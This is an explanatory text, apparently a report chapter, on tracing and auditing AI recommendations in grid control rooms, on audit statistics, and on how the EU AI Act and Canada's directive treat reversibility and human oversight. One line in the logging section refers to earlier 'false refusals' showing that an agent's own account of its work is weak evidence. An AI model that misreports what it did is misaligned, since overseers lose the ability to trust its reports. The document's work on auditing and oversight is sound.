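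Some objections depend on knowledge that the software lacks. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts at European transmission companies, finds that too little attention to operational constraints has held back the use of topology optimization tools. An engineer from the substation may know that a coupler is slow or that a switch needs someone on site, and so will add much more than a colleague who only looks at the same dashboard. But second opinions can lead people to reject more of the software's good advice, so a utility should probably keep them for decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

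### What overrides can teach the software

Utilities can use operators' reasons for rejecting recommendations to improve the system. If several operators reject plans because a crew is working beside a line, the utility can add the maintenance schedule to the program's inputs. Later recommendations should then account for crews without anyone having to object.

Overrides alone are poor training data, however. When errors are rare, most objections can be mistaken, as in the earlier example based on the teaching experts. Software that treated every objection as a correction would then learn mostly mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) studies programs that learn grid switching by copying expert decisions. A program trained this way on a control room's decisions could also copy the operators' habits,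 including excessive caution and mistakes made at the end of a long shift.

The utility also never observes what would have happened if the operator had accepted the recommendation. It can estimate this by simulating the rejected plan a day later, using measured flows instead of the forecast. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues suggest a similar check on the plans from GridOptions. The utility could then train the software only on overrides that the simulation supports. It should keep the results out of performance reviews, or operators may stop overriding and stop giving honest reasons.

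### Residents, customers and regulators

The people who bear the consequences of a recommendation are in the weakest position to challenge it. A household that loses power for an hour cannot know whether an AI system recommended the switching that caused the outage, and the decision has been carried out before anyone can complain. Utilities also keep many details secret for security reasons. For example, the researcher who observed TenneT's control room could not take photographs or disclose its location.

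In the EU, anyone who believes that a grid company has breached its duties under electricity law can complain to the national regulator, which normally has two months to decide. This may suit a solar developer who has been refused a grid connection, because the refusal will still be in force, but it is of little use against a switching decision that lasted an afternoon. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but excludes AI in critical infrastructure from that right. People can still complain to the authority that enforces the Act if they believe a company has broken it. In the United States, state utility commissions hear complaints and hold proceedings on prices, where consumer groups can question a utility's spending.

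Residents have a better chance of challenging slow decisions. In Flint, where AI was not involved, complaints about the water had failed, but independent measurements succeeded in September 2015. Researchers from Virginia Tech found high lead levels in samples that residents had collected, and a local paediatrician showed that the share of young children with raised lead levels in their blood had increased. The city switched back to Detroit's water the next month.

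Regulators can act earlier because they can demand information that residents never see. New York's new reports should show the state's regulators where utilities use AI, but not whether any particular recommendation was sound. The regulators would learn more by asking about the settings behind the recommendations. For example, customers pay for redispatch through their bills, and they suffer the outages if switching leaves the grid too weak. A company that moves the setting for its preference between the two from 0.25 to 0.75 makes that choice for customers in every later recommendation. A regulator could ask the company to justify the change publicly, months in advance, without revealing the location of any breaker.

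Outside engineers can help challenge a recommendation if they can inspect the software. Elia Group has put the code of its optimisation engine online, so anyone with the skills can examine how it searches for plans. But they can't reproduce a past recommendation without the company's grid data.

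## Tracing and auditing recommendations

Tracing means reconstructing one recommendation, from the readings the software received to what happened on the grid afterwards. For example, an engineer who wants to know why the software recommended opening circuit A last Tuesday needs the data it received and the version that was running that day. Auditing means judging whether the system and its users together perform well enough over many recommendations. Both require an audit trail, a record detailed enough to reconstruct each recommendation, its inputs and the human response.

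A trace and an audit can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Suppose an operator opens circuit A on the software's advice, and lightning disconnects circuit B ten minutes later. The trace may show that the data were right, every line was within its limit and nobody had forecast a storm, so the recommendation looks defensible and the outcome looks like bad luck. But if an audit of the past year finds that in 40 percent of cases the top-ranked plan could not survive the loss of one more line, the problem is mainly a faulty ranking rather than bad luck.

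### What an audit trail has to hold

The table shows a complete record for one case. As in the earlier example, a plant at the substation had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 MW. This time, nobody noticed before the switch.

| Item | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | 1,000 MW from the north; plant at 0 MW | Whether the data were wrong |
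| Version of the model and settings | Network model 41; preference for switching 0.75 | Whether somebody had changed the software |
| Options shown | Open circuit A at no redispatch cost; move 83 MW for €5,000 an hour | What the operator could choose from |
| Options discarded | Open the southern line: would overload the direct line | Whether the software ruled out a good plan |
| Stated confidence | 95 percent that the southern line stays below 550 MW | Whether such figures are accurate over many cases |
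| Human response, with time and reason | Accepted at 14:03:10, after 40 seconds: "cheapest, no work on B" | Whether anyone reviewed the advice |
| Command sent | Open circuit A, 14:03:12 | Whether the action matched the advice |
| Measured result | 558 MW on the southern line; prediction 500 | Whether the action worked |

The southern line carries 58 MW more than the software predicted. With the inputs and the network model, an engineer can recalculate the flows and find that an extra 70 MW at the substation would explain the difference exactly, so the plant's declaration was wrong. If the direct line's reactance had been out of date instead, as in another of the earlier examples, the line would have carried 600 MW. An engineer with a log of only the command and the result would see an overload but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

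The audit record has to keep the inputs as the software received them, because utilities correct their data later. If a technician fixes a false breaker position the next morning, the archive may show the right position for the whole previous day. An investigator working from the archive would then wrongly conclude that the software had ignored the correct position.

Discarded options are harder to record because a search through fifty switchable lines rejects or skips far more configurations than anyone could store. A practical record lists the best few rejected plans and the limit that ruled out each one. It cannot include a good plan that the search never reached. Finding such a plan requires a second method.

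An investigator can learn little from the confidence stated for a single recommendation, but an auditor can compare stated confidence with results across many recommendations. If 200 recommendations each came with 90 percent confidence, about 180 should have worked. If only 160 did, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the shortfall is 10 percentage points and the standard error is about 2.

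### Clocks, and the North American blackout of 2003

An investigator needs to know the order of events. Suppose the operator opens circuit A at 14:00:02 and circuit B fails at 14:00:05. If the clock at B's substation is four seconds slow, its recorder dates the failure to 14:00:01. The operator then appears to have opened A after B had failed, cutting the city's route through the substation, and an unlucky decision looks reckless. If every clock is accurate to within e seconds, two records reliably show the true order only when their times differ by more than 2e.

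Investigators had difficulty reconstructing the sequence of events after a blackout hit the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. AI was not involved. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official account, estimates that the blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Many facilities had recorders, but their owners had not set them to a common time standard, so investigators had to work through thousands of data items to put the events in order.

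Event times came from the stamp on each record, to the nearest second or sometimes a fraction of one, according to Modern Power Systems, a trade publication. Investigators reconciled the stamps mainly by cross-checking, which usually means finding an event that two recorders both registered, such as a sudden drop in voltage. If one recorder stamps the drop 15:20:10 and the other 15:20:14, subtracting four seconds from all of the second recorder's times aligns the two. The method fails if a clock drifts during the afternoon, or if several similar drops follow each other too quickly to match up.

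When the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the August 2003 blackout, it asked the organisations that balanced each area's supply and demand for data on independent power stations. It often could not get the data because nobody had recorded what those stations were producing. Some operators said that the data they did have were commercially confidential. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* reports that some companies did not submit complete data, and that the investigators warned it "may be impossible to ever completely prove" theories about events so hard to simulate. *Data Management Issues Associated with the August 14, 2003 Blackout Investigation* describes the work of managing the investigation's data, from the first days to the plans for better reporting of later disturbances.

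To understand why the operators did not react, investigators needed the history of the software as well as electrical measurements from the lines. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed, and a program that estimated the state of the regional grid was out of use. Investigators also found that some companies had not kept track of which version of their control software they were running. Without that record, an AI recommendation would be nearly impossible to trace.

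The investigators recommended recorders that take their time from GPS satellites, which was already fairly cheap in 2004. NERC (2014), the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, set the permitted clock error for such recorders at 2 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to put two events in order if they are more than 4 milliseconds apart, and a breaker takes about 100 milliseconds to open. ReliabilityFirst's *PRC-002-2 Corrective Action Plans* (2023) explains that this version of the standard gives a company 90 days to repair a failed recorder or submit a repair plan. These rules concern electrical recorders. A utility that keeps its AI logs on an office server with its own clock would bring back the timing problems of 2003, so the recommendation, the operator's click and the breaker's movement should all be timestamped from the same time source.

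### Protecting the record

After a costly failure, several people may have a motive to change the log. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. Each record's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone changes "accepted" to "rejected" in record 500 of 10,000, the codes for that record and every later one no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate those 9,501 codes in a fraction of a second with a computer. The utility therefore has to deposit the latest code with an outsider, such as the regulator, at regular intervals. The code reveals nothing about the grid, so this works even where security rules keep the log secret.

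A chain of codes shows that nobody has altered a record since it was stored, but it doesn't show that the record was accurate or that every action was logged. If a breaker's position was recorded incorrectly, the chain will preserve the error. An auditor can find missing entries by comparing the log with the breakers' own counters, since every movement should match a logged command.

The record of commands should come from the SCADA system, and the AI system should be unable to edit it. The false refusals described earlier show that an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence.

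### Replaying a recommendation

Replay means feeding the recorded inputs to the recorded version of the software and comparing the new output with the original. If they match, engineers can change one input at a time to find what produced the advice. In the example, the software again ranks opening circuit A first when the plant is set to zero, but rejects that plan when the plant is set to 70 MW because opening the circuit would overload the southern line. The false declaration was therefore enough to cause the bad recommendation.

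Reproducing a recommendation is easiest with an optimiser. But an optimiser that stops searching after three minutes may find a better plan if rerun on a faster computer, so the record should include how many steps the search took.

*The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are difficult to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models that vary their output. Even with a language model's randomness turned off, small rounding differences can change its answer when a server groups requests differently.

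A single replay that gives a different answer proves very little. If the model produces a certain bad recommendation 3 percent of the time, an engineer needs 99 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The effort may be worthwhile because the failure rate can help show what to fix. If the model recommends the wrong breaker in three replays out of a hundred, the same inputs usually lead to sound advice, and correcting the inputs will not remove the fault. The utility would do better to add a check on the output, or to run the model several times and compare the answers.

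Updates cause a different problem, because the old system may no longer exist. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight without changing its name. A forecasting model that retrains every night goes through 365 versions a year, and tracing a recommendation requires the version that produced it. The utility can save each version of its own models, but it relies on the supplier to save versions of the supplier's model. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available for as long as the utility keeps its records.

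For an agent, the stored records also need to include the documents it found and the answers it got from other software, since its advice depends on them. A replay should use those saved answers. The replay also has to run on a computer that isn't connected to the operational network, or the agent may send the original command to the breaker again.

When engineers cannot replay a recommendation exactly, the stored output still shows what the system recommended, but why it did so may remain uncertain. If the recommended actions are dangerous, this is a reason to choose a system that engineers can replay, even if a less predictable one performs slightly better on average.

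### Before deployment, at intervals and after incidents

Before deployment, auditors can run the system on past situations and on deliberately faulty data, and check its answers with separate calculations. They should also test the audit trail at this stage by asking staff to use it to reconstruct a few randomly chosen trial recommendations. Missing fields are easy to add before deployment, but nobody can add them to the record of an accident afterwards.

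Periodic audits look for changes over time, such as drift in a forecast or operators who no longer reject any recommendations. The results depend on which cases are sampled. A random sample of 300 recommendations gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but if 5 percent of recommendations come during emergencies, the sample will include only about 15 emergency cases. To learn more about emergencies, an auditor might instead sample 150 emergency cases and 150 ordinary ones. If 10 percent of the emergency recommendations and 1 percent of the ordinary ones are wrong, the simple average is 5.5 percent, which is much too high as an estimate of the overall error rate. Weighting each group by its share of all recommendations gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent.

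When NERC strengthened its audits after the 2003 blackout, it distinguished compliance audits, which check whether an organisation can document that it follows the standards, from readiness audits, which check whether it can do its job. An infrastructure company could document every procedure for an AI system and pass a compliance audit, but fail a readiness audit because no operator on the night shift can work without the software.

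The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wanted each compliance audit team to include experts from other regions and people from outside the electricity industry, such as aerospace, nuclear power or air traffic control. Outsiders are less likely to share a company's habits. This matters for AI because a team that chose a system and trained on it may take its advice for granted. The task force also called for audit reports to be public, except for passages on security.

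NERC planned to repeat its readiness audits every three years. That may suit an organisation whose equipment changes slowly, but an AI system updated quarterly would go through twelve versions between audits. A major update should trigger its own audit.

After an incident, auditors first trace the recommendation, then search the log for others with the same fault. If one false declaration got through, they should check every plant that declares its output the same way. They also have to allow for hindsight, because people who know that a decision ended badly tend to think the danger was obvious. One remedy is to mix the record of the incident with records of twenty similar cases that ended well, remove the outcomes, and ask engineers from another company which recommendations they would have rejected. If they would have accepted the one that led to the incident, it makes little sense to blame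 the operator.

### The limits of a clean audit

The formula used earlier to decide when an AI agent may act unattended also shows how little a clean audit can prove. When N independent cases contain no serious error, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is approximately:

ε ≈ 3 / N

An audit that finds no serious errors in 3,000 recommendations shows only that the serious error rate is below about 0.1 percent. A control room that receives 20 recommendations a day gets 7,300 a year, so it could still have up to seven serious errors a year with that result. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, auditors would need 300,000 recommendations without a serious error, or about 41 years' worth. One serious error among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16 percent.

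In practice the limit is usually higher still. Recommendations made during the same storm share a forecast and a network model, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the size of each group of related cases and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 cases provide as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.55 percent.

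Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 44 percent of them, as the teaching experts did in the earlier experiment, auditing 3,000 cases provides as much evidence as auditing 1,320 without missing any errors, and the limit is about 0.23 percent even if every case is independent. Auditors have more time than operators and can use measured results, so their catch rate should be higher, but a utility ought to test it with planted errors before relying on the audit.

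Auditors can learn more from the same number of cases by counting the conditions that lead to serious failures. Suppose 2 percent of recommendations leave the grid unable to survive the loss of one more line, and a line fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. A serious failure would then follow about 1 in 50,000 recommendations. Auditors can estimate the 2 percent from a few hundred cases and take the rate of line failures from decades of maintenance records. Counting serious failures directly would take 150,000 cases without one to support the same figure.

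This method's weakness is that multiplying the probabilities assumes the two events are unrelated. Storms make lines fail and also make the software more likely to produce unusual plans. If failures are ten times as common during the exposed periods, the true rate is 1 in 5,000. Counting near misses is still the better approach for rare disasters if auditors look at stormy days separately.

### Recommendations that nobody followed

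Auditors can't count all of the software's errors, because nobody finds out what a rejected recommendation would have done. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations. Operators follow 900, of which 9 turn out to be wrong, and reject 100. The error rate is 0.9 percent if all the rejected ones were sound and 10.9 percent if all of them were wrong. Auditors cannot narrow this range from the log alone, or tell from it whether the operators are good reviewers.

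The simulations suggested earlier for training the software can supply some of the missing data. Suppose they show that 30 of the 100 rejected plans would have failed. The software then made 39 errors in all, a rate of 3.9 percent. Operators caught 30 of the 39, or 77 percent, and rejected 70 of 961 good recommendations, or 7 percent. The last two rates are the h and f needed in the rule for deciding on prior review, and most utilities have no other way to measure them for their own staff.

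However, the simulation may be wrong in the same way as the recommendation. After the 2003 blackout, in which AI played no part, investigators found that planning models had often greatly underestimated how much reactive power the loads drew. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended regularly comparing simulations with real events. A utility can do this with the 900 recommendations it followed, since it has both a simulated and a measured result for each. Good agreement is encouraging, but the simulations could still be wrong for the 100 recommendations that operators rejected, because they may have rejected them for being unusual.

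Shadow mode, described earlier, in which the software runs without affecting operations, is very good for auditing forecasts, because the wind doesn't depend on the prediction and every forecast can be compared with what happened. It is less informative about actions. The utility learns how the software's plan worked only if the operator chose the same one, so it can't compare results in the cases an auditor most wants to compare, where the two disagreed.

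For actions that are easy to undo, the utility can also run experiments. It could follow a random tenth of the recommendations that operators consider inferior but harmless, and measure the results. The building-cooling trials described earlier similarly alternated between the AI and the conventional controller. No utility could responsibly experiment this way with a city's water source. For actions whose errors are permanent and most harmful, auditors have to rely on simulation and physical tests, which provide weaker evidence than live experiments.

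### How much to record

When an error is reversible, tracing can be part of the recovery, but it has to be quick because it uses up some of the time the operator has to decide. An operator with an overloaded line and 15 minutes to act needs to see the last few commands, and the state of the grid before them, on one screen. Often the operator should undo the action first and look for the cause later. The exception is a fault that would also affect the reversal. For example, if the software has the wrong position for a breaker, the reversal it proposes could be as bad as its original advice.

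When an error can't be reversed, a trace can still keep the utility from repeating it and establish who was responsible and who deserves compensation. People who distrust each other can take years to settle questions of responsibility and compensation, so the record needs to be more complete and better protected than one that only helps an operator reverse a switching operation.

Records also have to be kept for longer than the harm can stay hidden. According to NERC, an older standard, since replaced, required recorder data to be retrievable for ten days. That is long enough to copy the data after a blackout, which people notice immediately. It would not have been enough in Flint, where the harm stayed hidden for about a year, although AI was not involved.

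A sensible precaution is for the software to hold back any irreversible command until the complete record is stored. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, so that a full disk cannot stop anyone from relieving an overloaded line.

Reversible actions still need records, because they are far more common than irreversible ones and so supply most of the evidence for audits, and because people sometimes misjudge what they can undo. Storage is rarely a problem. A system that makes a recommendation every five minutes, as Google's cooling system could, makes 288 a day. At 1 megabyte per record, a year's records take up about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

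Operators' time is scarcer. Spending 20 seconds typing a reason for each of those 288 decisions would take 96 minutes a day. A utility could ask for a written reason for every irreversible action and for a random sample of the rest. It should ask equally often after acceptances and rejections. If only rejections require typing, accepting is easier, and the log will make the software look more reliable than it is.

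### Practice in 2026

Few utilities seem able to do any of this yet. An expert quoted by Wilden in October 2026 said that most utilities could not establish "what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but any utility can test its own records in an afternoon by trying to reconstruct ten past recommendations chosen at random. Even if it reconstructed all ten, up to 26 percent of its records could still be inadequate, at 95 percent confidence. Failing on the first one or two would be enough to show a problem.

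Regulators are starting with the more basic question of which systems exist. New York's order of 17 September 2026 covers electricity, gas and water companies, whose first twice-yearly reports were due in mid-November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the companies must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. It also says the commission will compare those policies and procedures with common frameworks for AI governance. The commission is also concerned about configuration mistakes and "functional brittleness".

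The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing its surroundings, so a company can't leave a tool off the list just because an operator always has the final say. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls the measure an audit, but so far it is closer to preparation for one, because auditors must know which systems exist before they can sample their recommendations. The commission could move towards a real audit by choosing a few recommendations from each company's systems and asking the company to reconstruct them.

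Arizona's regulator had opened its own inquiry in March. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) describes the inquiry's subject as the use of AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, so the inquiry is at least as much about adopting AI as about checking it. Some laws and the security agencies' 2025 guidance also call for records of what AI systems do.

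A run of computer failures in November 2026 showed how quickly the public now suspects AI. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed within the week. By 18 November, Mathis (2026) had published an article headlined *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

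In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) found no such simple connection. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its failure, and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA cited routine maintenance for its own failure, while the director of national intelligence cited urgent repairs of security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws.

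AI could therefore be to blame in several ways. An AI system may have taken the action that caused the failure, or recommended it to a person who did. It may have written the faulty software months earlier. Or, as apparently happened at the NSA, it may have found a flaw that people then repaired too hastily. An audit trail of recommendations and commands could show within hours whether an AI system took or recommended the action. Finding out whether it wrote the faulty software requires a record of how each piece of software was produced, going back at least to the summer in Microsoft's case. Outsiders had none of these records in November and had to take the companies' word for what had happened.

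## Reversibility in law and official guidance

Utilities that keep complete records of AI recommendations, or review them before acting on them, mostly do so by choice. Laws and official guidance are beginning to change this. Several mention reversibility, but often only to decide which AI systems to regulate or how quickly a company has to report a failure. The rules that link reversibility directly to human approval are either voluntary or apply to government offices rather than control rooms.

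### What counts as reversible in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including certain AI in critical infrastructure. The European Commission can add a use if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already on the list. Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for judging this.

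One criterion in *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

This rule fits the earlier cases fairly well. In Flint, where AI was not involved, the harm to residents' health would have counted as irreversible from the start, however quickly the city switched its water source back. A train that runs ten minutes late harms nobody's health, safety or rights, so the delay gives the Commission no reason to regulate a dispatching program. The definition of a reversible error needed a threshold for which losses count, and the Act has one. The threshold is crude, though, because a sprained wrist that heals in two weeks counts as irreversible, as does lead in a child's bones.

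The exclusion also leaves the criterion with little effect. The Commission can list a use only if it threatens health, safety or rights, and the Act never treats harm of that kind as easily reversible. Reversibility can therefore count against listing a use only when people can correct the outcome before it hurts anyone, for example by restoring the pressure in a water main before dirty water gets in. Even then, the Act refers to the technical solutions available, not to whether operators would use them in time. During Italy's 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI, a sufficient remedy was available but the operators did not find it.

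Another criterion is whether a person can override the system's decisions or recommendations. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that the Commission should give this criterion little weight unless someone has measured how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

The Act also uses the word "irreversible" in defining the serious incidents that companies have to report. These include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The 2024 Act gives the company that supplied the system two days to report such a disruption, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. Irreversibility therefore shortens the reporting deadline but does not add a check before the action.

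Read literally, the definition could exclude most blackouts, because power is usually restored. Spain restored its power within 16 hours after the April 2025 blackout. AI did not cause that blackout, but if an AI system caused a similar one, its supplier could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. The supplier would still have to report any deaths, or serious harm to property or the environment.

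Elsewhere, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Reversibility affects risk only if assessors measure severity by the harm that would remain after operators corrected what they could, which is how *L* was defined in the earlier rule for deciding on review. The Act does not require them to measure severity this way.

### The power to override, and the duty to keep logs

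Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

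The Act requires that people be able to reverse an AI system's output, but it doesn't require that they be able to reverse the effects, such as a loss of pressure after somebody has shut a valve. The requirement about stopping goes further, because the system must halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each recommendation, so a utility could comply by monitoring after the fact. The article requires prior review only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

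Under Article 26, a utility has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. (The Act calls the utility a "deployer". It uses "operator" for any company that supplies or uses an AI system, so a duty on operators is not a duty on control room staff.)

In a checklist on decisions about individuals, EDPS (2026) similarly recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people and society is higher, and allows lighter oversight where that risk is lower.

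Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the utility to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for harm that stays hidden as long as the water contamination in Flint, which did not involve AI.

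A log that meets these requirements may also lack the detail needed to trace a recommendation. For infrastructure, Article 12 does not specifically require the log to record which options the software discarded or why the operator accepted its advice. A utility that wants to reconstruct decisions will have to ask its supplier for more detailed logs than the law requires.

### Why most optimisers fall outside the Act

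Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI in infrastructure only when the AI is a safety component. The infrastructure it lists is critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. As amended, the Act defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second part of the definition can include software that nobody intended for safety. On that reading, a grid optimiser whose bad advice could black out a city might be a safety component. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading for infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of the infrastructure.

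The narrower reading also prevails in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), sets out three conditions that all have to hold:

1. The supplier intends the system as a safety component.
2. Its use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
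3. The authorities have designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

A system that only improves performance or efficiency, or reduces cost, does not meet the first condition. The draft gives examples of systems that do and do not meet this condition.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in data on load distribution or grid stability | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, where other systems handle safety |
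| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system | – |
| Gas | – | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems keep working |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Advice on traffic flow that does not directly change anything |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting or optimising network load |

The Act probably would not cover the software in the earlier grid example, which ranks "open circuit A" first because it is the cheapest option, since separate relays protect the lines. The Act might cover the same software if the supplier sold it to prevent dangerous overloads. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional and sales materials, so the supplier's brochure could affect whether Article 14 applies.

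The rules can require more oversight where errors are easier to reverse, which is the opposite of what the argument from reversibility recommends. A pressure sensor is classed as high-risk, although operators may be able to correct a false reading within minutes. A planning tool that recommended a cheaper water source would probably be classed as an optimiser and so fall outside the oversight rules, although its errors could last for decades.

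The Commission has a reasonable case for this distinction. Where independent protection works, a bad recommendation usually costs money and endangers nobody, and regulating every optimiser would add a lot of paperwork and little safety. But relays and interlocking cannot catch slow harm, such as the corrosion of Flint's pipes, which did not involve AI. Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile. The Commission treats surveillance of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, but not robots that patrol a heating plant and can only detect problems.

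The third condition creates another gap, because the same software can be classified as high-risk at a large utility and be unregulated at a small one that no authority has designated. A designated utility does not have to reveal its status to suppliers, and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its tender documents. Undesignated utilities could do the same voluntarily.

Railways and air traffic are not on the infrastructure list. AI there can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products covered by the section of Annex I that includes railway law, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 are not among them. Under the Act, the EU is to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes more detailed rules under the product laws in that section. A train dispatcher therefore cannot rely on Article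 14 for the power to override an AI recommendation, and has to look to railway law and the company's own procedures.

These boundaries may still change. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had not appeared by early December 2026.

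### A delay until December 2027

None of these oversight and logging duties applies to critical infrastructure yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald notes that the substance of the duties has not changed.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

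Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, but private utilities have no such deadline. A private utility that installs a system in November 2027 could run it for many years without meeting Article 14. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, which could end the exemption. Infrastructure companies often keep equipment for decades, so the exemption may matter more to them than the sixteen-month delay.

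### Canada's four levels

Canada's government has linked reversibility to human decisions much more directly. Before an amendment in 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorted automated decisions into four levels.

| Level | Impact | How long it typically lasts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
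| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, the system cannot make decisions unless a person intervenes at specific points. The step from Level II to Level III therefore resembles the step on the ladder of automation at which a recommendation no longer takes effect if nobody responds to it. Staff also need more training at Levels III and IV, and at least two outside experts must review the system at Level IV, compared with one at Levels II and III.

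A department determines its impact level by filling in a questionnaire. In an older version of that tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. Its current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, on a page dated May 2026, says the levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, along with the system's context and data. Reversibility is now one factor among several, but human involvement still increases with the level.

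The change came with a revision of the directive on 24 June 2025, which the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes as the directive's fourth review. The earlier proposals in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the scale from "easily reversible" to "irreversible and perpetual" and the requirement that a human make the decision at the top two levels. They also added a duty to document every human override and use these records to find and correct problems. A utility could adopt this practice for its own audits.

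Reversibility on its own adds little to the questionnaire's score. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and a system reaches Level III at 51 percent of that, or about 86 points. All 20 questions about impact, including those on reversibility and duration, are together worth 52 points, three fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible impact and no other points would score 31 percent, which places it in Level II, where no person has to make the decision. Without any impact points, a system could in theory still score 69 percent and reach Level III.

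Good safeguards can also lower the level. The questionnaire awards up to 77 points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and data checks, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of them has its risk score reduced by 15 percent. A system that scores 95 points for risk, or 56 percent, would be at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which is Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, even though the decision is as hard to undo as before. The deduction makes sense if the safeguards reduce errors, but most of them do not help anyone reverse the errors that still occur.

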